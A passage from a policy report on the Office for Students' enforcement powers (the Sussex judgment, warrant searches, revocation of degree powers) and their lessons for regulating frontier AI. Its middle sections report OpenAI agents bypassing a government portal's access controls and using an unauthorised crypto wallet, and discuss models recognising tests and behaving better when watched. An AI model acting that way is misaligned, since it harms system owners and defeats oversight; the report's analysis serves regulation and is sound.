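The OfS had also misunderstood free speech law. A university may restrict lawful speech in some circumstances if it acts proportionately, as the OfS's own guidance accepted. The OfS read the statement without giving proper weight to the university's free speech code, which was the main document on the subject. It also treated the threat of disciplinary proceedings as a breach of academic freedom, although the principle it was applying protects academics only from the risk of losing their jobs or privileges.

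The OfS never considered whether Sussex had already fixed the problems. It could still have fined the university, but it had to consider this first, because the Act directs it to take action only where needed.

The judge's most damaging finding was that the OfS approached the case with a closed mind. The month before the investigation opened, the OfS board had decided to look for cases to pursue. Susan Lapworth, then the director responsible for regulation and later chief executive, wanted one on free speech that would "send a strong signal". During settlement talks, officials refused to meet the university unless it accepted every alleged breach. A separate committee took the final decision, but it adopted the investigators' draft in full, and the judge found no evidence that it had thought independently enough to correct for the OfS's closed mind.

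Sussex did not win every point. It accepted that the 2018 statement was inconsistent with E1, if E1 applied to the statement. The judge confirmed that the OfS can examine internal matters that once belonged exclusively to a university's Visitor, a traditional office for settling disputes at some older universities. She also rejected an argument that the OfS should have weighed how its decision might damage Sussex's ability to compete.

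#### The aftermath

The OfS did not appeal. Its chair, Edward Peck, said in its *University of Sussex judicial review* that more litigation would not help students or universities. In October 2026 the High Court ordered the OfS to pay all the university's legal costs and refused the regulator's request for a 10% discount. The exact bill is not public, but Wonkhe's *OfS must pay full legal costs to Sussex* (2026) reports that the OfS had set aside £660,000, more than the fine it had tried to collect.

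The case changed behaviour at other institutions. The Office for Students' interim chief executive said in *OfS responds to University of Sussex judgment* that a dozen institutions, including Sussex, had amended policies that restricted free speech. One fine can therefore influence many organisations that were never investigated. But some of these institutions may have been responding to a reading of the law that the court later rejected.

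### Burden, speed and trust

The House of Lords committee had warned in 2023, before the judgment, that the OfS was often too controlling and combative. Universities told the committee that they were supplying more and more data without knowing what the OfS did with it, and that low-risk institutions saw little benefit from supposedly risk-based regulation. The committee also thought the OfS had paid too little attention to universities' worsening finances. In his review the following year, David Behan wanted the OfS to look further ahead, for instance by testing how a provider would cope if its student numbers fell. Both he and the committee wanted the OfS to shift its attention from routine paperwork to serious risks.

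The OfS has now accepted much of this criticism. Its *Lessons learned from the University of Sussex judicial review* (2026) lists 13 actions and commits the regulator to "no surprises". Officials will normally raise a concern early and let the provider respond before they consider a formal penalty. They will also meet any provider under investigation that wants a meeting, whether or not it admits a breach.

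Kernohan reports in *We're very sorry, and we won't do it again* that an internal review by the consultancy KPMG found that the line between making policy and enforcing it had blurred in the Sussex case, and that colleagues can find it hard to challenge senior managers' preferences once these gain momentum. Only 43% of institutions trust the OfS to treat them fairly. The regulator is setting up a specialist enforcement team and expects a wider review of its structure by the end of 2026. Sussex's vice-chancellor welcomed the changes but complained that the OfS had not spoken to the university while drawing up its lessons.

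The new edition of the framework gathers the changes made since October 2022 into one document, which addresses a smaller part of the problem. According to Greatrix, the OfS will also review the older wording, some of which dates from 2018. This should save universities time and make it harder for officials to apply rules that universities cannot easily find. However, consolidating the rules does not reduce the number of returns or speed up investigations.

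In 2023 Parliament required two new free speech conditions, E11 and E12, which will apply from 1 April 2027. Dickinson (2026), in *The tone has changed on free speech, but the architecture hasn’t*, argues that almost any breach of the free speech duties is likely to break both conditions, much as Sussex faced two findings over one set of documents. Early conversations may make such cases rarer, but they will not simplify the rules for a university that ends up in one.

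### Incidents at OpenAI

Frontier AI developers do not have to report to a regulator like the OfS, but some now publish their own accounts of what goes wrong. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a framework for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases where its models acted without authorisation, evaded oversight or otherwise misbehaved. An analyst quoted in *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior* (Chan, 2026) called the process "internal and voluntary", though a step in the right direction.

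By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company found or disclosed most of them months later. In one case, a model got around the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. In another, on 26 June, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. OpenAI discovered this only in September.

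The reports are more candid than a company's usual publicity. They describe how the models reasoned about whether they had permission, and one discloses that an automated grader did not consistently flag the hospital data download. Outside researchers can learn from them, whereas providers' reports to the OfS mostly stay between the provider and the regulator. But OpenAI chooses what to publish and when, and nobody outside the company can check whether the list is complete.

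#### The Australian Medicare portal

The best-documented delay concerns a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The dates come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which used emails and text messages released to the Australian parliament.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending hacks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
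| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date, after a review of billions of past runs | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible, keeps for tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff see the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials have been told | 92 |

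OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Australia's prime minister still said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have responded better. According to *Australia Moves to Tighten AI Oversight After OpenAI Security Incident* (Ofonagoro, 2026), the Australian government has since backed 18 recommendations on AI safety and plans a dedicated law in 2027.

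The comparison with the OfS's reporting rule is our own. If OpenAI had been required to report within five working days of recording the incident, its deadline would have been 19 August, and Services Australia would have learned of the breach 22 days sooner. The rule would not have helped during the first 54 days, when the company apparently had not noticed the breach. An AI law would therefore have to require developers to monitor their own agents, including during training and internal tests, and report what they find. OpenAI says it has now extended its monitoring to all such traffic and cut off models' access to the live internet during training and evaluation.

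The law would also need to say who receives the report. OpenAI's email went unread for almost 36 hours, and the news then took another week to reach senior officials. A regulator with a contact point staffed day and night could immediately warn the victim and the security services. The developer should also warn the owner of the hacked system directly, since the owner is usually best placed to fix the vulnerability.

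After an incident like this, a regulator could also use a specific condition to make the developer's promise to keep models off the live internet binding, without having to show that other developers need the same rule. The OfS's 28-day notice period would be too long if a model was still attacking other systems. Its exception for urgent suspensions is a better precedent, although an AI law would have to base the exception on danger to the public rather than to public money. The developer could have its hearing after the regulator had acted.

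### When a fine costs less than waiting

A company deciding whether to break a rule can compare the gain with the expected fine, which is the size of the fine multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a developer can earn an extra £100 million by skipping two months of required tests and releasing a model early. Its yearly revenue is £2 billion in Britain and £20 billion worldwide. The table applies the OfS's 2% cap to its British revenue and the EU's 3% cap to its worldwide revenue.

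| Cap | Largest fine | Chance of detection | Expected fine | Early release pays by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of British revenue | £40 million | 25% | £10 million | £90 million |
| 2% of British revenue | £40 million | 100% | £40 million | £60 million |
| 3% of worldwide revenue | £600 million | 10% | £60 million | £40 million |
| 3% of worldwide revenue | £600 million | 25% | £150 million | −£50 million |

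Under the OfS's cap, the developer would profit even if it was certain to be caught. If the chance of detection were 25%, the fine would have to exceed £400 million to remove the incentive. Real companies would also consider lawsuits, lost customers and objections from staff, so some would test properly anyway. But the regulator should not rely on a penalty that the least careful developer can treat as a business expense.

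The law could raise the cap on fines or require the developer always to hand over its gain. The regulator can also increase the chance of detecting a breach by requiring developers to keep records of every test and by protecting employees who report breaches. Suspension may deter developers more than these measures. A developer with British sales of £2 billion a year would lose roughly £164 million in sales during a 30-day suspension.

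But heavy penalties can discourage honest reporting. If a developer that reported an incident always paid £20 million, while one that hid it had a 25% chance of paying £40 million, hiding it would cost only £10 million on average. Cutting the fine to £5 million for developers that report promptly would make reporting cheaper than hiding. The law could then reserve its largest fines for concealment.

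The Sussex judgment is relevant because an AI regulator would be tempted to make an example of someone. With so few companies to regulate, almost every fine would be a test case. HSF Kramer's *When regulators overstep* concludes from the judgment that regulators must keep an open mind. In practice, that means the officials who choose and investigate a case should not also write the final decision, and those who decide should have enough time and technical help to disagree with the investigators. The regulator would also need money for litigation. The OfS set aside £660,000 for Sussex's legal costs, but a dispute with a company worth hundreds of billions could cost far more.

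### When to reassess a model

An annual return suits a university, whose courses and finances usually change slowly, but a frontier developer's return would arrive after the risk had changed. If a model came out on 1 January and the developer had five months after the end of the year to file, the regulator might not read about it for 17 months. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners in late June 2026, and by mid-October its flagship was GPT-6 Astra. At that rate, a developer could change its flagship ten times during an investigation as long as the one into Sussex.

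The annual return would still be useful for things that change slowly, such as ownership, finances and the number of safety staff. Specific events should trigger all other reports. The following list is our own suggestion, and the deadlines are only a starting point.

| Event | When the developer reports it | What the regulator reassesses |
|---|---|---|
| A model enters an outside system without permission, or escapes a test | Within 24 hours of discovery | Containment and monitoring, for every model the developer is running |
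| Someone steals a model's weights | Within 24 hours of discovery | Security, and what a thief could do with the model |
| Tests show a large increase in a dangerous ability | Within five working days, and before wider use | The model's safeguards |
| Staff start using a more capable model internally | Before they start | Access, monitoring and the model's ability to act alone |
| A model gains new tools, such as live internet access or the power to make payments | Before the change | The combination of model and tools |
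| The developer weakens a safeguard or replaces the system that monitors its models | Before the change, unless it is an urgent repair | Whether the remaining controls are enough |
| The developer plans to publish a model's weights | Well before publication | Everything, since it cannot take them back |

A routine update that triggers none of these would need no approval, though the regulator could test a few at random to check that developers classify them honestly. If every update needed approval, the regulator would soon face the complaint that universities made about the OfS, that it collects more information than it can use. It would also need a looser test of risk than section 7 of the 2017 Act provides, because a developer can comply with every existing rule and still discover that its new model can do something dangerous that no rule covers.

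## Entering premises with a warrant

The OfS's reporting rules work only if providers tell the truth. If the OfS suspects that a provider is hiding something, it can ask a magistrate for a warrant to enter the premises, search them and take away evidence. Section 61 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* creates this power, and Schedule 5 sets out how it works.

### Which premises the OfS can search

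The power covers "supported" providers, meaning registered providers that receive money from the OfS or run courses that qualify for student loans. It also covers "linked institutions", organisations that help to provide courses on a supported provider's behalf. The provider or linked institution must occupy the premises, which must be in England and have some connection with its higher education courses.

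| Premises | Can the OfS seek a warrant? |
|---|---|
| The main campus of a university whose students get loans | Yes |
| The offices of an unregistered company that teaches for that university | Yes |
| The university's campus in Wales or abroad | No |
| A registered college with no OfS funding and no courses that qualify for loans | No |
| A lecturer's home | No |
| A data centre that a cloud company runs for the university | No, though officials may be able to open the files from the university's own computers |

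The rule on linked institutions lets the OfS search a franchise company that never joined the register, but the suspected breach must be the university's. If a franchise company had invented attendance records, the OfS would have to connect the fraud to a condition that bound the university. This could be a registration condition, or one attached to a grant or to a course's eligibility for loans.

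Schedule 5 covers only ongoing registration conditions, so the OfS could not get a warrant just because it suspected a new applicant of lying on its form. If an AI law copied this rule, officials could not search the offices of a company that trained a powerful model without applying for a licence, because the company would have no licence conditions to break. The law would have to make suspected unlicensed training a separate ground for a warrant.

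### What the magistrate must decide

Under Schedule 5 to the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, the magistrate must be satisfied on four points:

1. **Suspicion.** There are reasonable grounds for suspecting that the provider is breaking a condition or has broken one.
2. **Seriousness.** The suspected breach is serious enough to justify entering the premises.
3. **Necessity.** Officials need to enter in order to find out whether the breach happened.
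4. **Refusal or risk.** The occupier has refused entry or probably will, or a request might defeat or seriously damage the purpose of the search.

Suppose a former registrar tells the OfS that a college keeps two sets of exam marks, the real ones and a set of higher ones for the regulator. The registrar saw both, so the OfS has reasonable grounds for suspicion. The matter is serious because false marks make the college's degrees worthless as evidence of what a student knows. The real marks exist only on the college's system, and its managers could delete them within minutes of receiving a letter from the OfS.

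The OfS would have a weaker case if the college's external examiners held copies of the real marks. It could ask the examiners for them, so it would struggle to show that it needed to enter the college. Even when an application passes all four tests, the magistrate can refuse it, because under Schedule 5 the magistrate "may" issue a warrant.

### From the application to the search

A search goes through the following steps.

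1. **Authorisation.** The OfS or the education secretary authorises an official in writing to use the power.
2. **Application.** The official applies in writing and answers the magistrate's questions on oath. The official does not have to tell the provider, or anyone else whom the search may affect.
3. **Warrant.** The warrant names the official, the premises and the occupier, and identifies the suspected breach as far as possible. It allows one entry unless it says otherwise.
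4. **Entry.** Officials must arrive at a reasonable hour and within one month. If the magistrate issues the warrant on 10 March, they have until the end of 9 April. They identify themselves, show the warrant and hand over a certified copy.
5. **Search.** They can inspect items and copy documents to find out whether the breach happened. They can seize only what they reasonably believe to be evidence of it.
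6. **Record.** They must try to give the occupier a notice of what they have taken, why, and which condition they think the provider has broken. They must also leave the building as secure as they found it.

Officials can bring equipment and anyone else they consider necessary, such as a computer specialist. A police officer may accompany them if the warrant allows it, and only the officer may use reasonable force. An official can order an employee to hand over a memory stick, but nobody may search a person under this power.

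Officials can seize a computer, check how it operates, and require the people who use or run it to help. They can also demand documents in a legible form that they can take away. A "document" means anything that records information, including files stored elsewhere that a computer on the premises can open. A college therefore cannot put its records out of reach just by keeping them with a cloud company. Schedule 5 does not require the server to be in England, although copying files from another country could conflict with that country's law.

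Officials may keep what they seize for as long as necessary. If they want an item only as evidence for a prosecution, and a photograph or copy would be enough, they must return the original.

### Explanations, and the fine for refusing

During a search, officials can require anyone on the premises to explain an item or say where to find it. This puts pressure on people to incriminate themselves, so Schedule 5 generally bars prosecutors from using the answers in a criminal trial of the person who gave them. Prosecutors can use an answer if the charge is obstructing the search or making a false statement, or if the defendant brings the answer up.

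An exams officer might admit, for example, to changing marks on a manager's orders. Prosecutors could not use the admission to convict the officer of fraud, but nothing in Schedule 5 stops the OfS from relying on it when deciding whether the college broke a condition. The protection covers only the answer, so if the officer points to a filing cabinet, Schedule 5 does not stop prosecutors from using the papers inside.

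Anyone who intentionally obstructs a search or ignores a reasonable demand commits an offence, unless they have a reasonable excuse. The maximum penalty is a fine of £2,500, which is level 4 on the standard scale for minor offences.

That is a weak deterrent when the hidden evidence could lead to a fine of £500,000 or more. A provider that obstructed officials would probably also break its duty to supply information, so the OfS could also fine it under its ordinary powers. An AI regulator would need a heavier penalty. The FRONTIER Act, the American bill, proposes penalties of up to $1 million a day for denying a verifier access.

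### Material that officials cannot take

Schedule 5 exempts three kinds of material from search, using definitions from the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

| Material | Definition in the 1984 Act | Example at a university |
|---|---|---|
| Items subject to legal privilege (section 10) | Communications between lawyer and client "made in connection with the giving of legal advice to the client", or for legal proceedings, and items enclosed with them | A solicitor's letter on whether the university has broken a condition |
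| Excluded material (section 11) | Personal records, and human tissue taken for diagnosis or treatment, that someone holds in confidence through work; journalistic material held in confidence | Notes kept by the student counselling service |
| Special procedure material (section 14) | Other material that someone acquired or created through work and holds subject to "an express or implied undertaking to hold it in confidence", or to a legal duty of secrecy; other journalistic material | Data that a drug company has lent to a laboratory in confidence |

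"Personal records" here means only records about someone's health, counselling or welfare. Legal privilege does not cover items held "with the intention of furthering a criminal purpose", so a manager cannot protect a forged document by sending it to a solicitor.

Special procedure material is the category most likely to cause trouble. A university's own secrets do not qualify unless it owes someone a duty of confidence over them. But it might argue that it owes its students such a duty over their marks and attendance records. If a court agreed, officials looking for falsified attendance could not take the main evidence.

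The police can ask a judge for confidential business material under a separate procedure in the 1984 Act. Schedule 5 has no such procedure, so the OfS would have to rely on its ordinary demands for information, even though it searched the premises because the provider might not answer them honestly.

### No known searches

We found no record that the OfS has searched premises under a warrant. It may have applied for one without anyone reporting it, because officials do not have to notify the provider and Schedule 5 does not require the OfS to publish its applications. But a search of a university would probably have been reported.

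The OfS has probably had little need to enter premises with a warrant, because refusing its requests for information would be too damaging for most providers. Its Sussex investigation depended on the wording of policy documents, not on hidden records. The possibility of a search may make some providers more cooperative, but we have no evidence either way. An AI regulator could therefore borrow the detailed legal text of Schedule 5, but there is no experience to show whether the power works.

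### Why an AI regulator also needs routine inspections

A warrant under Schedule 5 is for investigating a suspected breach. The schedule does not allow routine inspections, such as a hygiene officer's visit to a restaurant kitchen, which need no suspicion. A search under warrant also differs from a quality assessment, in which academic experts visit a provider that expects them and judge whether its courses are good enough.

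An AI regulator with only a search power would depend heavily on tip-offs. It could act if an employee reported that managers had hidden a test result, but it would not learn that a company's monitoring team was too small if the staff had not noticed. A licence condition could deal with this by giving inspectors a right to visit at, say, two days' notice. They could check who has access to a model's weights, watch how staff respond to alerts, and compare a sample of test logs with the results the company reported.

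The two powers would support each other. If a developer turned inspectors away, it would break its licence and help the regulator pass the fourth test for a warrant. Developers would also have less to fear from a search if they had let inspectors in before, because inspectors who already understood their systems would be less likely to mistake a harmless gap in the records for a cover-up.

### A search for a hidden test result

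Schedule 5 is about universities, so we have invented the following case. A licensed developer has an office in London. A condition of its licence requires it to report any test in which a model gives a beginner substantial help with making a pathogen. In March it reports that its new model gave no such help. In April an employee tells the regulator that the model did badly in a test on 3 March, and that managers then repeated the test with easier questions and reported only the second result.

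The employee gives a date and the name of the test, and has a screenshot of the score. That should be enough to justify suspicion, whereas a rumour on social media that the company was "hiding something" would not be.

If the allegation is true, the regulator may have approved a model that could help someone kill many people. A magistrate would probably readily find that the seriousness test is met.

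It is harder to show that a search is necessary. The regulator could test the model, which might reveal whether it was dangerous but not whether managers knew that in March. Officials need the company's records to prove concealment. However, if the employee had already copied the complete log, the magistrate might reasonably ask what a search would add.

**Refusal or risk.** An engineer can delete a log in seconds. The regulator has a strong argument for arriving without warning.

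The magistrate would probably grant the warrant, but only because the licence required the developer to report this kind of result. If the licence had required only "appropriate" testing, the regulator would struggle to identify a breach, so the usefulness of the search power depends on how specific the licence conditions are.

What officials could collect under Schedule 5's rules would depend on where the material was and whose secrets it contained.

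| Material | Could officials take or copy it? |
|---|---|
| Test results and staff messages on office computers | Yes |
| Test logs on a server abroad | Yes, if an office computer can open them |
| The model's weights | Probably, under the same rule, if they bear on the suspected breach |
| A lawyer's advice on whether to report the test | No, unless someone holds it to further a crime |
| An outside tester's report that the developer has promised to keep confidential | Probably not |
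| Customers' private conversations with the model | Probably not |
| Computers at the company's headquarters in California | No |
| A laptop at an employee's home | No, though the office may have copies of its files |

The search power has a worrying gap for reports by outside testers. Developers often need specialists to assess biological or cyber risks, normally under confidentiality agreements. A developer with something to hide could promise the tester to keep the report secret, then argue that officials may not access it. An AI law should say that no private agreement can exempt safety tests from a search.

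Remote access is just as unreliable. Officials can copy a file on an American server only while a computer in London can open it. Someone at headquarters could switch off the London office's access as soon as the officials arrived, and Britain would have little practical power over that person. A cautious company might never give the London office access.

The regulator could reduce both problems by requiring developers to keep a copy of every safety test log in Britain. It could also require them to submit a digital fingerprint of each log on the day of the test. This is a short code computed from the log, and it changes if anyone alters the log. The regulator could hold the fingerprint without seeing the log, and later use it to check whether the log had been altered. But a fingerprint would not reveal a test that the developer never logged.

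### Understanding the model

A model's weights are a very long list of numbers, so officials who took away a full set could not tell by reading it whether the model would help with a pathogen. They would have to run the model on suitable computers, connect it to the tools it normally uses, and test it with and without its safeguards. Schedule 5 lets officials check the operation of a computer and bring specialists with them, but its powers were designed for evidence that somebody can understand by reading it.

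Testing a model properly also takes time. Suppose inspectors have 500 tasks, run each one ten times because a model's answers vary, and need 20 minutes for each run. One copy of the model would take 69 days. A hundred copies could finish in about 17 hours, but the inspectors would need the developer's computers or a large cluster of their own. They could not do this during a search, so an AI law should give them a separate right to test the model over several days or weeks.

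They would also need skilled people to design the tests and interpret the results. Narayan, the minister for AI, told Parliament that the government could not rely solely on developers to assess the risks of their own models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee argues that the government cannot manage AI safety unless it assembles the right skills, and that it must constantly refresh them. Although AISI is the obvious place to find such people, the regulator would do better to hire some testers of its own and ask AISI only for advice on methods, so as to protect AISI's voluntary access.

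#### When the model recognises the test

A surprise visit may catch staff unprepared, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested. AISI reported in December 2026 that models often recognise evaluations. A model that does so may behave as usual, but it may also behave better, in which case a good result is little evidence of how it will behave in ordinary use.

Suppose a model uses passwords without permission in 4% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never does this in the tests it recognises. Inspectors would see the problem in only 0.4% of their tests.

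| | Model never recognises a test | Model recognises 90% of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Misbehaviour per test | 4% | 0.4% |
| Expected cases in 200 tests | 8 | 0.8 |
| Chance of seeing no cases at all | About 1 in 3,500 | About 45% |

The inspectors could do everything correctly and still have nearly an even chance of finding nothing. Running 2,000 tests would make finding nothing very unlikely, but only because the model in this example fails to recognise some of them as tests. If it recognised all of them, running more of the same tests would not help.

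Inspectors can make tests more realistic, for instance by building them from real tasks. They can also look for signs that the model has detected a test, and compare its behaviour with and without those signs. Records of ordinary use may be the best evidence, because they show what the model did when no inspector was involved. But they contain customers' confidential work, which officials probably could not take under Schedule 5. An AI law would need to let inspectors examine the records with names and private details removed, perhaps inside the developer's systems.

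Whether a model recognises a test matters less for some questions. If it writes a working attack on a hospital's network during a test, it has that ability whether or not it recognised the test. Inspectors should be more cautious about a failure, since the model might have held back. They should be most suspicious of a good result on behaviour, such as following instructions and staying within its permissions.

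### The October 2026 amendment

The government proposed a power to inspect AI developers while Parliament was debating the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the rules that protect essential services, such as energy and hospitals, from cyber attacks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced on 12 October that ministers would look at strengthening the bill. They wanted better protection against "loss of control", where an AI system evades human oversight, and a way to identify and report near misses as well as serious incidents.

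Ministers tabled the amendment a week later, on 19 October. According to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*, the amendment would help the government learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and stop them from happening again.

Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause much more broadly, as letting the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to run their own tests, and sanction those that refuse. A developer could count as a "critical supplier" under the bill if an energy company or data centre used its model. Smith wrote as a critic of the clause, and the government's stated aim is narrower, but a power to investigate incidents would not be much use if it covered only the premises of the company using the model, because the cause might be in the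 model.

Copying section 61 would not work for an AI regulator, because the OfS's power to search providers depends on them or their students receiving public money. The bill would instead base the power on an essential service's use of the developer's model. Few leading developers could avoid such use for long, wherever they have their headquarters. But this would not help with a model that a company had so far used only internally.

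On safeguards, secondary legislation and consultation with industry will follow the amendment. Telecompaper also reports a commitment to share information abroad only with partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the United States, which would give developers some protection for their secrets. Schedule 5 is much more definite, because Parliament wrote the tests for a warrant, the limits on seizure and the protection against self-incrimination into the Act itself. If ministers leave equivalent rules on AI inspections to secondary legislation, they can change them more easily, and MPs will have less chance to improve them.

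Smith's complaint about scrutiny is partly justified. The government introduced the clause at the last main stage for amendments, and Smith expected only one real chance to debate it, on 26 October. The bill returned to the Commons on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider it again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). But Parliament usually spends little time on each change at that stage, and this clause deserved a committee hearing with developers and security experts.

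The bill would also require regulated organisations to report a serious incident within 24 hours and send a fuller account within 72, according to Business Quarter. This would include incidents that compromise a system's security without interrupting the service. Inspectors could compare the power company's report with the developer's logs, and a large difference might justify a closer look.

#### Would inspections drive developers away?

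Smith also warns that Britain depends on American and Chinese models and could receive them later if it adds more regulation. The article cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that, compared with the United States, developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK and 11% in the EU.

These numbers are weak evidence about the effect of inspections. Britain had no power to inspect frontier developers when the researchers collected the data, so something else must have caused the British delays. The EU's four extra percentage points could be due to its AI Act, its privacy rules or commercial decisions. An inspection after a serious incident also need not delay a release. A developer would have more reason to stay away if it thought officials could enter at any time and take its most valuable asset.

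### Protecting secrets without giving a warning

A model's weights may have cost billions of pounds to produce, and anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. Officials could copy it over an ordinary fast connection in about four and a half hours and carry it out on a portable drive. Spies and criminals could then try to steal the regulator's copy, which might be less secure than the developer's.

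Officials should therefore leave the weights where they are. They could bring their own questions, test the model on the developer's computers, and take away only the results. The developer might swap in a safer model for the inspection, so officials would need to compare the digital fingerprint of the weights they test with that of the model in public use. If they feared that someone would destroy the weights, they could require the developer to keep a sealed copy on site, under joint control.

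Trade secrets in test logs and training methods are easier to handle. A regulator can limit who reads them, keep them off shared systems, and punish officials who leak them, all without announcing the search in advance. Developers might reasonably worry that an official will leave to join a competitor, so the law could impose a waiting period before such a move.

The hardest conflict is between surprise and the developer's right to be heard, because a company cannot argue against a warrant it does not know about. Requiring notice would let the company respond but would make the search pointless. The developer's protection therefore has to come from a judge's scrutiny of the application beforehand and a quick hearing afterwards.

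The magistrate's role matters because officials with a closed mind, like those in the Sussex case, could swear truthfully to every fact in a warrant application but leave out facts that weaken it. Schedule 5 requires them to answer the magistrate's questions on oath, but a magistrate may not know enough about AI to ask the right ones. An AI law should require the applicant to set out the evidence on both sides, including innocent reasons for repeating a test. Developers do rerun tests when a grading program has failed, for example.

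An AI regulator should apply to specialist judges for its warrants. Under the Competition Act 1998, the Competition and Markets Authority applies to the High Court or the Competition Appeal Tribunal for warrants to search business premises. A judge with an independent technical adviser could decide whether officials needed a model's weights or whether three weeks of logs from one test would be enough.

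After the search, officials could seal any material that the developer claimed was privileged or confidential, and an independent lawyer could sort through it before investigators saw it. The developer could ask for a hearing within a few days. If the judge found that the regulator had misled the court, the regulator would have to return the material, destroy its copies and pay the developer's costs. The search would preserve the evidence in the meantime, whereas a developer that received a written request might destroy it.

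## Revoking a status granted under earlier law

A search might show that a university has invented exam marks for years. If a fine or a new condition would not be enough, the OfS can remove the university from the register and revoke its degree awarding powers and its right to call itself a university. It can do this even if the Crown or Parliament granted the powers and title long before the OfS existed.

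### Register, degrees and title

Under the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017*, these are three separate decisions.

| | Removal from the register | Revocation of degree awarding powers | Revocation of university title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sections | 18–20 | 44–49 | 58–60 |
| What the provider loses | Access to public money and the other benefits of registration | The right to grant its own degrees | The word "university" in its name |
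| Main grounds | A breach that fines and suspension have not cured, or could not | No registration, or very serious concerns about quality or standards | No registration, no power to award full degrees, or a change in circumstances |
| Notice | Reasons and at least 28 days to reply | The same | The same |
| Appeal to the First-tier Tribunal | Only for an error of fact, an error of law or an unreasonable decision | The tribunal decides afresh and can hear new evidence | The tribunal decides afresh and can hear new evidence |
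| When it takes effect | Once the time for appeals has passed or all appeals have ended | The same | The same |

In each case the OfS must consider the provider's reply before it decides. A provider can also appeal against the date alone, or speed up the process by saying it will not appeal.

The OfS must remove a provider that has permanently stopped providing higher education. Otherwise it can remove a provider only for breaching an ongoing condition. It must also have already fined or suspended the provider for breaching that condition or another, or have concluded that fines and suspension would be too weak. It can reach that conclusion without having tried them.

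When a university appeals against losing its degree awarding powers, the tribunal can replace the OfS's decision with any other that the OfS could have made, such as letting the university keep the power to award undergraduate degrees. The tribunal has less scope in an appeal against removal from the register. But loss of registration is a ground for revoking degree awarding powers, so a university could lose its registration appeal first and begin the appeal over its powers with the main ground already decided against it.

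### Conditions A, B and C

Section 44 covers degree awarding powers that the OfS granted itself. The OfS can revoke them only if one of three conditions applies.

- **Condition A:** the provider has ceased to be registered.
- **Condition B:** the OfS has concerns about the quality or standards of past or present teaching, and they are so serious that restricting the powers would not be enough.
- **Condition C:** circumstances have changed since the provider got its powers, and the OfS has equally serious concerns about its future teaching.

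If a university had invented marks only in its business school, the OfS could stop it from awarding business degrees. If the central exams office had invented marks for every department, a restriction by subject would achieve little, and condition B would probably apply. Condition C might apply if a new owner dismissed most of the lecturers in August, and the OfS would not have to wait until students arrived in September.

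Before it revokes powers under condition B, the OfS must get expert advice on the provider's quality and standards. An outside body, the Quality Assurance Agency, gave this advice until the OfS took over the assessments in April 2023. When no outside body does the assessments, section 46 requires a committee most of whose members do not belong to the OfS. That majority is worth having because the OfS can approach a case with a closed mind, as the judge found it did in the Sussex case.

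The Act does not require this advice under condition C, even though predicting bad teaching is harder than finding it. The Act's procedure for revocation also does not require the OfS to tell the education secretary, although section 47 requires this when the OfS gives degree awarding powers to a provider that has never worked with a validating partner.

### Powers from the Crown or Parliament

Section 45 of the *Higher Education and Research Act 2017* applies nearly the same conditions to powers granted by Royal Charter or an earlier Act, even those granted indefinitely. It also ended any older authority to vary or revoke those powers, so only the OfS and Parliament can now do so.

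Condition A in section 44 requires that the provider has "ceased" to be registered, whereas in section 45 it requires only that the provider is not registered. An old university that never applied to join the register would therefore meet the section 45 condition, so in practice it would need to register to keep awarding degrees.

Condition C also works oddly for old institutions, because the first half of the test would be easy to meet. Almost everything about the University of Birmingham, for example, has changed since its charter of 1900. The second half protects such institutions, because it also requires the OfS to have serious concerns about future teaching.

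A university whose powers were revoked would still exist as a legal body and could teach for another university's degrees. According to the 2022 edition of the framework, it would have to amend its charter to reflect the loss, and the education secretary could make the change if it did not. The Office for Students adds that ministers cannot use this power to revoke a whole charter.

The OfS can revoke a university title, whatever its origin, if the institution is unregistered, has no degree awarding powers, or can award only foundation degrees, which are shorter than bachelor's degrees. It can also revoke the title if circumstances have changed so much that the title appears "no longer appropriate" to the OfS.

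The last ground is much looser than anything in sections 44 and 45. The OfS does not have to show that teaching is poor or ask for expert advice. A university could in theory keep its degree awarding powers but lose its title because the regulator no longer thought the title suited it. The fresh hearing before the tribunal is the main defence against that.

### How the OfS says it would decide

The Office for Students says in *Regulatory advice 17* (2019) that it expects to revoke degree awarding powers rarely, usually after closer monitoring, specific conditions and restrictions on the powers have failed. A restriction might limit a university to certain subjects or to undergraduate degrees, or stop it from validating other colleges' courses. The regulator would review each restriction within 12 months.

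The OfS is stricter with providers outside the register. Its framework says it "may" revoke their powers, while the advice says it will "normally" do so, because it could not monitor their standards.

If the OfS wanted both to remove a university from the register and to end its degrees, it would act in this order:

1. It tells the university that it intends to remove it, and allows at least 28 days for a reply.
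2. It decides, and waits for any appeals to finish.
3. Once the removal is complete, it gives notice that it intends to revoke the degree awarding powers, with another 28 days for a reply.
4. It decides again, and waits for any appeals against that decision.
5. It makes an order, which is a statutory instrument, the kind of secondary legislation that ministers normally make.

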